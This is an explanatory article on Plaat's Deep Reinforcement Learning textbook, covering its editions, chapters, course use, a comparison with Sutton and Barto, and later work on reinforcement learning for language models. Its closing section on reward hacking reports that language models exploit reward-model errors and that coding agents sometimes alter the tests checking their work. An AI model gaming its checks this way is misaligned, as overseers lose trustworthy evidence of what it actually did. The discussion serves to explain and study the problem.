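# Aske Plaat's Textbook "Deep Reinforcement Learning"

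## What is the book, and which version should one read?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Aske Plaat, is a graduate textbook that Springer published in June 2022. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, programs learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with many layers replaces the tables of values or actions that older methods used. Researchers have used this combination to build programs that play Go and poker better than the best humans. Plaat also keeps a free preprint on arXiv, a public repository of research papers, and last revised it in April 2023. The revised preprint is the better version for most purposes because it contains material that the first printed edition lacks.

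Plaat is Professor of Data Science at Leiden University in the Netherlands. He was scientific director of its computer science institute from 2016 to 2023, according to his university staff profile, *Aske Plaat*. His earlier work was on game-tree search, the methods chess and checkers programs use to look ahead through possible moves. In 1994, he and three colleagues introduced one such method, MTD(f).

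The book grew out of the master's course that Plaat teaches at Leiden. Parts of it draw on the course's previous textbook and on lecture notes by his colleague Thomas Moerland. While writing it, Plaat worked with other colleagues on survey articles about model-based learning, multi-agent learning and meta-learning, which the book covers in its later chapters.

Plaat writes for graduate students of artificial intelligence, and for researchers and practitioners who want to understand the methods and their difficulties. He assumes a bachelor's-level knowledge of computer science or artificial intelligence, some Python, and basic set theory, graph theory, probability and information theory. Appendix A reviews the mathematics for readers who are rusty. Students who have never taken a course on neural networks can get the necessary background from the chapter-length Appendix B, which Plaat recommends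 reading before chapter 3. He expects reinforcement learning to be new to many readers and teaches it from the beginning.

### Finding a supermarket

Chapter 2 opens with a story about someone who has just moved to an unfamiliar city and needs groceries, but has no map and a dead phone. After some wandering, the newcomer finds a supermarket and writes the route in a notebook to get home again. On the next trip, the newcomer can follow that route or look for a quicker one. Looking takes time, and is only worthwhile if the newcomer stays in the city long enough to benefit from a shorter walk.

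This story illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The newcomer is the *agent*, the learner that chooses actions. The city is the *environment*, which returns a new situation and a reward after each action. Each location is a *state*, and the *actions* available there are moving one block left, right, forward or back. The *reward* is a number that measures how well the agent is doing, in this case based on the length of the walk. If every block subtracts one point, a twelve-block route scores minus twelve and a nine-block shortcut scores minus nine. Using the known route is called *exploitation*, and trying another is called *exploration*.

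A *policy* is the rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. A full policy covers every corner in the city, so unlike directions from the front door, it still helps someone who has strayed from the route. As the notebook fills up, it becomes a rough map of where each move leads, which Plaat calls the agent's local transition model.

In supervised learning, a program studies a finished set of examples labeled with the correct answers. A reinforcement learning agent instead gathers its experience one step at a time, and its own choices determine what that experience contains. It also gets less informative feedback, just as a long walk shows that the route was poor but not which turn was the mistake. Plaat warns that because the policy selects the actions whose rewards then update it, an agent can settle into a mediocre habit and never collect the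 evidence against it. The advantage is that the agent can keep learning for as long as the environment remains challenging, while a program eventually learns all it can from a fixed dataset.

A notebook is enough for the city because an avenue and a street identify each corner, and each corner needs one line. In an Atari video game, however, the state consists of all the pixels on the screen, and no computer could store a line for every possible picture. A deep network replaces the notebook with an adjustable function that takes the pixels as input and produces an estimate, for example of how good each action is. Because the network learns patterns that many screens share, it can often give a usable estimate for a screen the agent has never encountered. But it only approximates what a table would store in a separate entry for each state. Plaat uses "deep" to mean that the network has more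 than one layer of neurons between its input and its output.

Plaat places deep reinforcement learning in a two-by-two table. The rows are learning from a fixed dataset and learning by interaction, and the columns are states that a few numbers can describe and states that take very many.

| | Low-dimensional states | High-dimensional states |
|---|---|---|
| **Static dataset** | Classic supervised learning | Deep supervised learning |
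| **Interaction between agent and environment** | Tabular reinforcement learning | Deep reinforcement learning |

The supermarket belongs in the lower left cell and the Atari game in the lower right. The book's order follows from the same scheme. Chapter 2 covers tabular reinforcement learning, Appendix B covers deep supervised learning, and everything from chapter 3 onward builds on both.

### Plan of the chapters

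After an introductory chapter, Plaat divides the field by whether the agent uses a model, a function that predicts the next state and reward. Chapters 2 to 4 are on model-free methods. Chapter 2 covers tabular methods, chapter 3 covers deep networks that estimate the value of actions, and chapter 4 covers learning a policy directly, which suits robot arms and other machines whose movements vary continuously. Chapter 2 is not entirely model-free, since it also teaches value iteration, a planning method that needs a model.

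Chapters 5 and 6 cover model-based methods. In chapter 5, the agent has to learn the model from experience. In chapter 6, the model is given, because the rules of chess or Go determine which position follows from a move. The agent then improves by self-play (training against copies of itself).

Chapters 7 to 9 cover specialized topics. Chapter 7 is about several agents that compete or cooperate. Chapter 8 is about hierarchical learning, which breaks a long task into subgoals. Chapter 9 is about meta-learning, which uses experience of earlier tasks to learn a new, related task faster. Chapter 10 is a short outlook on open problems. In addition to the two appendices for revision, a third lists software.

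Each technical chapter begins with an intuitive example, followed by sections on the kind of problem, the agents (the algorithms) and the environments in which researchers have made those algorithms work. In chapter 3, the problem is that large state spaces do not fit in memory, the agents are algorithms that learn values with a deep network, and the environments are the Atari games. A summary and suggestions for further reading follow these sections, then quiz questions and larger programming exercises, which Plaat describes as "some doable, some quite challenging". Each technical chapter also has at least one hands-on section with code or links to code.

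| Chapter | Subject | Pages in the 2023 preprint | A hands-on example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Learning with tables | 44 | Taxi, a small grid puzzle |
| 3 | Deep networks that estimate values | 26 | The Atari game Breakout |
| 4 | Learning the policy directly | 30 | Simulated bodies in the physics program MuJoCo |
| 5 | Learning a model | 28 | PlaNet, an agent that plans with a learned model |
| 6 | Self-play | 44 | The board game Hex |
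| 7 | Several agents | 34 | Hide-and-seek |
| 8 | Subgoals | 18 | An agent with several levels of control |
| 9 | Meta-learning | 28 | Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks |

The book gives the most space to tabular methods and self-play, and the least to hierarchical learning. Plaat designed it for a one-semester course, but suggests that teachers who want to go slower and deeper can split it into a basic course on chapters 2 to 5 (128 pages) and an advanced one on chapters 6 to 9 (124 pages). The split is probably better for newcomers, because chapters 2 to 5 already cover a lot.

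### Versions and translation

The arXiv preprint, Plaat (2022), *Deep Reinforcement Learning, a textbook*, has five versions. Plaat posted the first on 4 January 2022 and the second on 5 February. Springer published the paperback, Plaat (2022), *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, on 12 June 2022, with 406 pages plus 15 of front matter. The third and fourth versions of the preprint followed on 15 and 19 June. Their files are almost exactly the same size as the February version's, so the changes were probably small.

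In response to readers' comments, Plaat added descriptions of Monte Carlo sampling and n-step methods, two standard ways of estimating values from experience, to the fifth version, dated 23 April 2023. He also improved the explanation of on-policy and off-policy learning. These are basic topics, and a beginner who reads the 2022 printing will miss the first two and get a weaker explanation of the third.

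The free text is therefore newer than the one on sale, and no second edition seems to have appeared as of December 2026. The preprint's title page still refers readers to Springer for the "final authenticated version", which a scholar may prefer for a formal citation. The page numbers in the two versions differ. A retailer's table of contents for the 2022 edition, on NJ Corrections Bookstore's page *deep reinforcement learning*, puts chapter 3 on page 63 and chapter 6 on page 147, while in the 2023 preprint they begin on pages 67 and 151. The four-page gap begins in section 2.2, where Plaat added the new material. The retailer's list may come from a draft, since it has chapter titles that Plaat did not keep, so the gap in the printed book could be different. It is safer to cite chapters and sections than pages.

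Tsinghua University Press published a Chinese edition, *深度强化学习* (Plaat, 2024), translated by Yin Haiying, in June 2024. Yin worked from the 2022 Springer text, and the acknowledgments lack Plaat's note on the 2023 changes, so Chinese readers who want the additions need the English preprint. The printed book ends after chapter 10. Readers have to download the references and appendices, including the revision material in Appendix B, using a code on the back cover.

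### Use in courses

The book remains in use at Leiden. The teaching list *Plaat, prof.dr. A*, from the university's computer science institute (LIACS), includes the master's course Reinforcement Learning in every academic year from 2021–22 to 2026–27. The next run starts on 5 February 2027, with Plaat and Felix Kleuker as instructors. It lasts 14 weeks and has no final exam, according to the course page, Leiden University's *Reinforcement Learning*. Students complete four assignments in pairs and defend each one in a short interview with a teaching assistant. The grade is the average of the four marks.

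The course requires students to read the book, and they should read each chapter before the lecture on it. The course expects more prior knowledge than the book does, since it assumes that students already know deep learning. The instructors used to give a refresher lecture based on Appendix B, but dropped it because too few students wanted it.

Leiden University's main textbook on the reading list is the free revised preprint from 2023, so Plaat's own students use that version. The list also includes a 2024 survey by Plaat and colleagues on reasoning in large language models, for a last lecture on how reinforcement learning relates to these models. For the tabular fundamentals, the university recommends Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, the standard work in the field.

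The book is the only one on the *Reading list for Reinforcement Learning, TDDE78, 2026*, for a course at Linköping University in Sweden. There are few published reviews, if any, so adoption by other teachers is almost the only outside evidence of how they regard the book, and one reading list is weak evidence.

### The other book by Plaat

The textbook is easy to confuse with its predecessor, Plaat (2020), *Learning to Play*, a 330-page Springer book on reinforcement learning and games. The Leiden course used the earlier book before the present one existed. Plaat aimed it at advanced undergraduates as well as graduate students, and used two-player games to explain the methods. Its chapters run from reinforcement learning through heuristic planning (search guided by rules of thumb), adaptive sampling and function approximation to self-play. Unlike the later book, it has no separate chapters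 on teams of agents, hierarchical learning or meta-learning.

Plaat posted the older book, *Learning to Play* (2020), on arXiv on 12 October 2026, so a reader who comes across it as Plaat (2026) could mistake it for a successor to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Readers mainly interested in how game programs search will find more in the older book, *Learning to Play*, which covers classical search algorithms as well as learning methods. The current textbook focuses on learning, but chapter 6 has sections on minimax, the classical way of choosing a move against a best-playing opponent, and on Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by sampling continuations. The description on the Leiden reading list, that the current textbook deals purely with learning methods, is therefore broadly right but slightly oversimplified.

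Weatherwax (2024), *Deep Reinforcement Learning by Aske Plaat*, a set of worked answers that circulates online, carries the textbook's name but uses chapters from *Learning to Play*. Its chapter 3 is "Reinforcement Learning" and its chapter 4 is "Heuristic Planning", whereas the textbook's chapters 3 and 4 cover deep value-based and policy-based methods. The answers also stop at the start of chapter 4, so they are of little use to a student working through the textbook's exercises.

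## How does the book teach the basics, and how does it differ from Sutton and Barto?

Chapter 2 covers problems small enough for a computer to store every value in a table. Plaat uses them to introduce the mathematics behind all the later methods, moving quickly and including a lot of code. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the second edition of *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, spend about four times as many pages on the same material and explain more of the reasoning behind each method.

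### States, rewards and values

Plaat describes a task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of making decisions one after another. It has five parts, (S, A, T, R, γ):

- S is the finite set of states.
- A is the finite set of actions.
- T, the transition function, gives the probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state.
- R gives the reward for each such transition.
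- γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A state therefore has to include everything relevant about the past. In chess, the positions of the pieces are not enough, because a player's right to castle depends on earlier moves.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some point in a run onward, with one more factor of γ for each step of delay:

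R = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

In Plaat's example, the rewards are −1, −1 and 20, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 20 = 14.3. With γ = 1 it would be 18, and with γ = 0 only the first reward would count. In tasks that never end, a γ below 1 also keeps the sum from growing without limit.

Chance can affect both the agent's choices and the environment, so the same policy can produce different returns. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the average return expected from that state under a given policy. If a policy leads to a return of 20 in 60% of runs and 10 in the other 40%, the value is 16. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking that action first and following the policy afterward. An agent with accurate Q-values can pick the action with the highest one. With only V, it would also need a model to predict where each action leads.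 Sutton and Barto explain this point more clearly than Plaat does.

The Bellman equation, which Richard Bellman published in 1957, relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ Tₐ(s, s′) ( Rₐ(s, s′) + γ V(s′) )

The value of a state s is the average of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′. This average weights each action a by the policy's probability of choosing it, π(a|s), and each next state by its transition probability. Working backward through the example above shows the recursion. The last step is worth 20, the step before it −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17, and the first −1 + 0.9 × 17 = 14.3.

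Value iteration, the first algorithm in the chapter, turns this equation into a procedure. It starts with arbitrary values and repeatedly goes through every state, giving each one the value of its best action, until the values stop changing much. They converge to the optimal values, but the method is slow, and the agent must know T and R. The chapter's other algorithms learn from experience instead.

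### Learning from whole runs or single steps

All of these algorithms adjust an estimate in the same way:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (target − old estimate)

The learning rate, α, sets how far the estimate moves. The algorithms differ in the target.

Monte Carlo methods use the actual return as the target, so they can update only at the end of an episode (a complete run). Temporal difference learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988, updates after every step. Its target is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, r + γV(s′). Updating one estimate partly from another is called bootstrapping. An n-step method is a compromise that adds up several real rewards before using an estimate.

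Suppose an agent goes through the three-reward run above with current estimates of 4, 10 and 15 for the three states, and α is 0.1. The estimate for the first state then changes as follows:

| Method | Target | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-step temporal difference | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 | 4.4 |
| Two-step | −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 15 = 10.25 | 4.625 |
| Monte Carlo | 14.3 | 5.03 |

To show why it helps to update a prediction before the outcome is known, Sutton and Barto use the example of a commuter who expects to get home in 30 minutes. After 25 minutes the commuter is stuck in traffic, with perhaps 25 more to go. A Monte Carlo method would correct the original prediction only on arrival, while a temporal difference method would start moving it toward 50 minutes right away.

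Bootstrapping can also make better use of the same data. In another of their examples, an observer sees eight short episodes. One starts in state A, moves to state B with no reward, and ends with no reward. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1. B's estimated value is therefore 6/8, or 0.75. Monte Carlo gives A a value of 0, because the only episode that included A had no reward. Temporal difference learning, repeated on these data until the estimates stop changing, gives A a value of 0.75, because A led to B. If the process is Markov, the temporal difference estimate should predict future episodes better.

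One-step updates spread information about a reward slowly. If only the goal of a maze gives a reward, the first successful run improves the estimate for just the last move, while a ten-step method improves the estimates for the last ten. Sutton and Barto tested many values of n, the number of steps, on a random walk through 19 states, and intermediate values gave the smallest errors over the first ten episodes. On a five-state version, one-step learning consistently beat Monte Carlo, though they caution that nobody had proved either method faster in general.

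### SARSA and Q-learning

A common way to balance exploitation and exploration is ε-greedy selection, in which the agent usually takes the action that looks best but picks one at random with a small probability ε, such as 10%. Plaat explains the trade-off with drug trials. In a conventional trial, patients stay in their groups until the end, even if one drug is clearly doing better. In an adaptive trial, doctors gradually give more patients the drug that looks best, while still testing the others.

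Exploration raises the question of what to learn from a deliberately random action. SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, a′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Q-learning uses the value of the best available action instead:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Suppose the current estimate for a move is 4, its reward is −1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. In the next state the best action has a value of 7, but the agent explores and takes one with a value of 3.

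- SARSA: 4 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.9 × 3 − 4) = 3.77
- Q-learning: 4 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.9 × 7 − 4) = 4.13

SARSA lowers its estimate of the move's value, while Q-learning raises its estimate. The two updates would have been the same if the agent had taken the best action. SARSA is *on-policy* because it evaluates the policy the agent is following, including its exploration. Q-learning is *off-policy* because it evaluates the greedy policy while the agent follows a more exploratory one.

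Plaat mostly presents this as an argument for Q-learning, since a poor exploratory action does not lower its estimate for the previous move. He adds that SARSA does not converge to the optimal policy if ε stays fixed, although it can if ε gradually falls to zero. He names predictable behavior as the main advantage of on-policy learning but gives no example.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference between Q-learning and SARSA with an agent that has to cross a grid along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. With ε at 0.1, Q-learning finds the shortest path, right along the edge, but random steps sometimes take the agent over. SARSA learns a longer path farther from the cliff and earns more reward during training. SARSA may therefore be the better choice when mistakes during learning are expensive, for example with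 a real robot.

### The Taxi problem

Plaat has readers try these ideas on Taxi, a puzzle in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid must pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. The taxi can be in 25 places, the passenger in five (four stops or the taxi itself), and the destination in four, which makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. The six actions are four moves, pick up and drop off. Each action loses 1 point, a delivery earns 20, and an illegal pick-up or drop-off loses 10.

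Readers solve the puzzle with two programs. The first uses value iteration, which reads the transition probabilities from the simulator and computes a policy without trial and error. The second uses Q-learning, which has no access to those probabilities and fills a table of 500 × 6 = 3,000 values from experience. Q-learning runs for 1,000 episodes with α = 0.2, γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1. A short test program then runs the learned policy 100 times and prints the average number of steps and illegal actions.

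The Q-learning code is short enough to follow by hand. Every entry in the table starts at zero. The first time the taxi attempts an illegal drop-off in a state, the entry for that action becomes 0 + 0.2 × (−10 + 0.7 × 0 − 0) = −2. An ordinary first move brings its entry to −0.2. Untried actions still have a value of zero, which is higher than the values of those the taxi has tried, so the agent explores more than it would from ε alone. After the first delivery, later updates carry part of the reward back through the table, one move at a time.

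The chapter ends with 24 short questions and four programming exercises. One exercise asks readers to run SARSA on Taxi, using code that Plaat supplies, and compare its routes with Q-learning's. The programming exercises are probably the best part of the chapter for a beginner, because the programs are small and changing α or ε has visible effects.

Some of the code, however, does not work as printed. The separate Monte Carlo listing, which Plaat calls a complete working algorithm, indexes an empty Python list by state and action and uses an undefined variable. It is better read as an outline. The discount factor may also confuse readers, because Plaat writes that discounting makes no sense in tasks that end but uses values of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 in the Taxi programs. This does no harm here, since the shortest route still has the highest return.

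### A mistaken explanation of bias

The chapter could mislead a beginner about why Monte Carlo methods have low bias. Bias is error that remains after averaging over many samples, and variance is the scatter from one sample to the next. Plaat correctly describes Monte Carlo as having low bias and high variance, and one-step temporal difference learning as the reverse. But he attributes the low bias to the agent's action choices, which he calls "fully random" and uninfluenced by earlier rewards.

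Plaat's own Monte Carlo code contradicts this. It uses ε-greedy selection with ε = 0.1, so at least 90% of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, based on earlier rewards.

Sutton and Barto explain bias in terms of the update target. A state's value is by definition the average return under the policy, so the return from any one run is correct on average, whether the policy is random or greedy. A temporal difference target contains an estimate, so any error in that estimate carries over into the target.

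The earlier example of a state worth 16 shows the difference. Monte Carlo targets from that state are 20 in 60% of runs and 10 in the rest. They average 16, so they have variance but no bias. Now suppose a second state always leads to the first, with no reward and no discount, and the agent currently values the first at 12. The one-step target for the second state is always 12. It has no variance, but it is 4 below the true value, and choosing actions at random would not correct it.

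Even with Monte Carlo, the target is unbiased only for the policy that produced the run. The stored estimate is biased because it moves just a tenth of the way toward each new return, so it still reflects its starting value and the returns of older policies.

Much like Sutton and Barto, Plaat attributes the bias in temporal difference learning to old values that linger in the estimates. Soon after, he also calls greedy action selection "high bias" because it relies on few samples. That is a problem of too little exploration, and using the same word for both makes them easy to confuse. A student who took the passage literally might expect a greedier policy to bias Monte Carlo targets, or more exploration to remove the bias from temporal difference targets.

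### Coverage of the two books

The main text is about 480 pages long in Sutton and Barto and 286 in Plaat's 2023 preprint. The page counts below are approximate and come from the tables of contents.

| Subject | Sutton and Barto | Plaat |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that use tables | 172 | 44 |
| Linear approximation of values | 18 | No section |
| Eligibility traces | 34 | No section |
| Learning the policy directly | 18 | 30 |
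| Psychology | 36 | 1 |
| Neuroscience | 44 | No section |
| Deep networks for Atari games | 5 | 26 |
| Self-play in board games | 17 | 44 |
| Several agents | 3 | 34 |
| Subgoals | 3 | 18 |
| Meta-learning | No section | 28 |

Plaat's most important omission is probably linear approximation, a method between tables and deep networks that estimates a state's value as a weighted sum of features, such as a robot's position and remaining battery power. As in a deep network, changing one weight affects many states at once, but the mathematics is simple enough to analyze. Sutton and Barto work through the main part of a proof that one-step temporal difference learning is stable with linear approximation. They also show that its final error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error possible with the same features, which is a factor of ten when γ = 0.9. Plaat goes straight from tables to deep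 networks, where such guarantees are much harder to obtain.

Plaat also leaves out eligibility traces, which keep a fading record of recent states so that each new reward can update all of them at once. They serve a similar purpose to n-step methods, but the agent does not have to wait n steps before it learns.

Neither book is a rigorous work of theory. Sutton and Barto state in their preface that they did not aim for a formal treatment, and they put the harder mathematics in boxes that readers can skip. Like Plaat, they refer readers to the original papers for the convergence of Q-learning. But they give more of the reasoning than Plaat does, and usually add an experiment that shows when one method does better than another. They also teach how to predict the returns of a fixed policy separately from how to find a better policy, while Plaat teaches the two together.

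Sutton and Barto have long chapters on psychology and neuroscience, in which they compare the algorithms with experiments on animal learning, and the temporal difference error with the activity of dopamine neurons. Plaat has only about a page on psychology, and his page on biology is mainly about algorithms that imitate nature, such as ant colony optimization.

The differences in notation can confuse anyone who uses both books. Sutton and Barto write G for the return and R for a reward, while Plaat uses R for both. Sutton and Barto also consistently give the reward for the action at time t the index t + 1. Plaat gives it the index t when he defines the return, but t + 1 in the SARSA and Q-learning formulas.

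### Which book to choose

Plaat's book suits readers who want to get to deep reinforcement learning quickly. Sutton and Barto's book is better for readers who want to know why the algorithms work, who plan to design new ones, or who come from psychology or neuroscience. However, it has little on modern deep methods and almost nothing on teams of agents.

The reading list for Plaat's course at Leiden University calls Sutton and Barto's book arguably the "Bible of Reinforcement Learning" for the fundamentals. It recommends chapters 1 to 8, chapter 12 up to section 12.2, and chapter 13, about 220 pages. This selection includes the basics of eligibility traces but skips chapters 9 to 11, so students who follow it still miss linear approximation.

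A shorter combination would be chapters 3 to 6 of Sutton and Barto, about 94 pages, alongside chapter 2 of Plaat and its Taxi exercises. Readers could add sections 9.1 to 9.4 of Sutton and Barto, on approximation, before starting Plaat's chapter 3. Sutton and Barto's web page also offers their full text as a free PDF, along with code and slides. Readers who send in their own answers for a chapter can get the official solutions, although the set is incomplete.

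## What limits and open problems does the book name, and how have they fared?

In chapter 10, an outlook, Plaat identifies the combinatorial explosion of decisions as the main difficulty in deep reinforcement learning. With four choices at every corner, there are about a million possible ten-block walks (4¹⁰) and about a trillion twenty-block walks. An agent cannot try them all, so it needs what Plaat calls the right inductive bias, a built-in assumption that lets it exploit structure in the problem.

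He divides future research into three challenges and assigns techniques to each.

| Challenge | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Solving larger problems faster | Latent models (compressed models of the environment), curriculum learning in self-play (starting with easier tasks and moving on to harder ones), hierarchical learning, transfer learning (reusing what a network learned on one task for another) and meta-learning, curiosity as a reward |
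| Solving problems with more agents | Hierarchical learning, leagues in which whole populations of agents train against each other |
| Interacting with people | Explainable AI, generalization |

The last row is the weakest because generalization matters just as much to a robot working alone in a warehouse, and neither technique helps an agent learn what people want from it.

Plaat considers tabular methods, and deep model-free methods for a single agent, well established. He describes the deep algorithms as mature and well understood, although they need a lot of experience to learn. He considers learned models, self-play, teams, subgoals and meta-learning advanced areas, where experiments usually take a lot of computing power and the results are less robust. The results also depend heavily on tuning hyperparameters, the settings a programmer chooses before training, such as the learning rate.

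This division is a little too neat, because even the mature methods are not guaranteed to work. In a footnote to chapter 2, Plaat warns that deep off-policy methods may never converge, because they combine bootstrapping with an approximate value function. Researchers do know how to make the mature methods work in many cases.

Researchers have since applied several of the advanced techniques to language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a newer textbook that Plaat coauthored on language models that act as agents, describes curricula that start a model on general web text and move on to mathematics and code. It also describes world models that generate new environments for agents to train in. Progress with many agents is harder to judge, because prompts strongly influence how simulated societies of language models behave, and researchers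 struggle to check whether that behavior is realistic.

### Poor generalization

Plaat points out that reinforcement learning agents often overfit, meaning they learn the details of their training environment and fail outside it. This is a particular problem when researchers move an agent from a simulator to a real robot.

Most of Plaat's evidence is in chapter 9, on meta-learning. Meta-World tested six algorithms on a set of 50 different tasks for a robot arm. One was MAML, which looks for network weights that a little more training can adapt to a new task. The algorithms handled small variations reasonably well, such as an object in a different position, but struggled to learn several tasks at once, even when there were only ten.

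Meta-Dataset combines ten image collections, including ones of aircraft, fungi and traffic signs. The best methods had reached accuracies in the high nineties on older tests that used a single collection. When classifiers were tested on a different collection from the one they had trained on, most accuracies were between 40% and 60%, though those for birds and flowers were in the 70s and 80s.

Alchemy is a 3D video game that generates new levels with a shared hidden structure. Its designers can calculate how an ideal player would act and compare agents with that standard. Two strong deep learning agents were weak at meta-learning, and did worse as the tasks became more diverse.

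Of these benchmarks, Alchemy provides the most direct evidence that agents fail to transfer what they have learned. An agent that cannot learn ten Meta-World tasks at once fails during training, before it is tested on a new task. Meta-Dataset tests image classification, so it involves no agent or environment.

Much of the progress since then has come from large language models. Given a few worked examples in a prompt, a large model can often do a new task of the same kind without any change to its weights. Van Duijn and colleagues treat this kind of learning, called in-context learning, as a form of meta-learning. Plaat was therefore right that experience of many tasks would make new ones easier, but the most successful method has been pretraining on enormous amounts of text. His chapter mentions GPT-3, an early large language model, only briefly, as an example of transfer learning.

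Generalization has also become harder to measure, because training data now include so much of the internet that a test question meant to be new may already be in them. Van Duijn and colleagues recommend checking for this, and note that many benchmarks keep some of their questions private. They also report that models that predict the right behavior in words often fail to act on it. A high score on written questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent will cope with a new environment.

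### Explanations people can trust

Plaat argues for explainable AI because people trust advice more when it comes with reasons. They can ask a doctor or financial adviser to explain a recommendation. Programmers can often explain the output of older symbolic programs too, by tracing the path through a decision tree and translating each choice into words. Deep networks are usually more accurate but much harder to interpret. Plaat hopes for methods that combine the two approaches, such as building a decision tree from a trained neural network.

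Language models have changed the problem, because they can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the stated reasoning may have had no part in producing the answer. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects the actual cause of the answer. An unfaithful explanation could make matters worse by leading people to trust the answer without good reason.

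The newer textbook has a chapter on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network. In one method, activation patching, researchers replace part of the network's internal activity and see whether the answer changes. If it does, that part helped to cause the answer. The book cites evidence that in sufficiently large models, written reasoning can also be a cause of the answer. It still lists explainability among the field's unsolved problems and calls it essential in medicine.

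### Narrow machines and hybrid intelligence

Plaat ends by arguing that human intelligence is general, while artificial intelligence is specialized and has difficulty learning from other tasks. He writes that computers had surpassed people at chess, Go and poker, but that people were still better at most other things, such as pouring water into a cup, writing poetry and falling in love. He concludes that people can benefit greatly from "hybrid intelligence", in which specialized programs support their general abilities.

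The book's claim that AI is narrow has aged worst. A single language model can now translate, answer questions, write code and solve mathematical problems. Van Duijn and colleagues judge that models have effectively solved the benchmarks of broad knowledge.

Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues later wrote in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) that language models had made progress in poetry "by some standards". A year after that, Plaat's new textbook lists poetry among the tasks they do well. Poetry is no longer a good example of something machines cannot do, though this does not settle whether they write better poems than the best human poets.

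Pouring water has held up better as an example of the general manual skill robots lack. Robots can pour in controlled conditions, and vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements, can learn from a robot's own actions. But van Duijn and colleagues report only limited results for surgery, and a person can probably still handle unfamiliar objects in an ordinary home much more easily than a robot can.

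Hybrid intelligence remains a sensible goal, though for a different reason. In 2022, Plaat wanted people to supply the breadth that machines lacked. In the newer textbook, people stay involved in medical decisions, and most automated trading plays only a supporting role, because models make mistakes and someone has to be responsible for the consequences.

### Reinforcement learning for language models

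The most important development that Plaat did not anticipate is the use of reinforcement learning to train language models. The language model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token (a word or part of a word) is the action. The model first learns to predict text, then goes through supervised learning on good answers, and then reinforcement learning, which takes two main forms.

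The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the preferred ones come out higher. In a common version, the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

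If the scores are 2 and 1, the predicted probability is 73%. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. Developers use this training to make models more helpful and less offensive, but van Duijn and colleagues warn of an "alignment tax", a loss of factual recall or creativity.

The second form uses verifiable rewards. A program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code compiles, and gives a reward of +1 or −1. A popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a method in Plaat's chapter 4 that learns the policy directly and limits how much each update can change it. GRPO samples several answers to one question and compares their rewards. Suppose one of four answers is correct. The average reward is (1 − 1 − 1 − 1) / 4 = −0.5, so the correct answer is 1.5 above average and each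 wrong one is 0.5 below. The update makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model has nothing to learn from comparing them, so the questions must be neither too easy nor too hard for it.

GRPO also saves memory, because the group average replaces the separate network that PPO normally uses to estimate values.

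The last lecture of Leiden University's course partly fills this gap with *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024). The survey discusses how early language models often got simple word problems wrong, such as how many pieces are left when someone eats a third of a pie cut into twelve. Asking a model to work step by step helps. Other methods search through several partial solutions, much as game programs search through moves.

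In their 2025 survey, Plaat and colleagues extend the subject to models that use tools, control robots or interact with other models. They argue that agents can generate new training data by acting, provided people or programs check the results. In 2022, Plaat had already named this as an advantage of reinforcement learning.

### Human preferences and bad rewards

The index of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* has no entry for human feedback, preferences, safety or reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Plaat's only citation of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 paper that discusses reward hacking, is in the chapter on meta-learning.

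The omission matters because Plaat recommends reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide an agent toward a distant goal. He says it can let an agent solve a problem it otherwise could not, but he does not warn that the extra rewards can backfire.

The Taxi puzzle shows how this could happen. Suppose a programmer adds a 5-point bonus for every legal pick-up, to encourage the taxi to collect its passenger. Each action still deducts 1 point, so the taxi gains 4 points from a pick-up. It may put the passenger down at any of the four stops, and loses only the usual 1 point for doing so. The taxi can therefore gain 3 points every two actions by repeatedly picking up and dropping off the same passenger at the same stop.

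With the discount factor of 0.7 that Plaat uses for Q-learning, doing this forever gives a return of

(4 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 6.5

Picking up the passenger and delivering them to a destination eight moves away gives a return of only about 2.6. The best policy under the new rewards is never to deliver anyone, and a better learning algorithm would only find this policy sooner.

Learning rewards from people can reduce this problem but does not remove it. A reward model only estimates what people prefer, and a language model can learn to exploit errors in that estimate. Automatic checks can also be exploited if they accept wrong answers or shortcuts. For example, coding agents sometimes alter the tests that check their work.

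### Newer overviews

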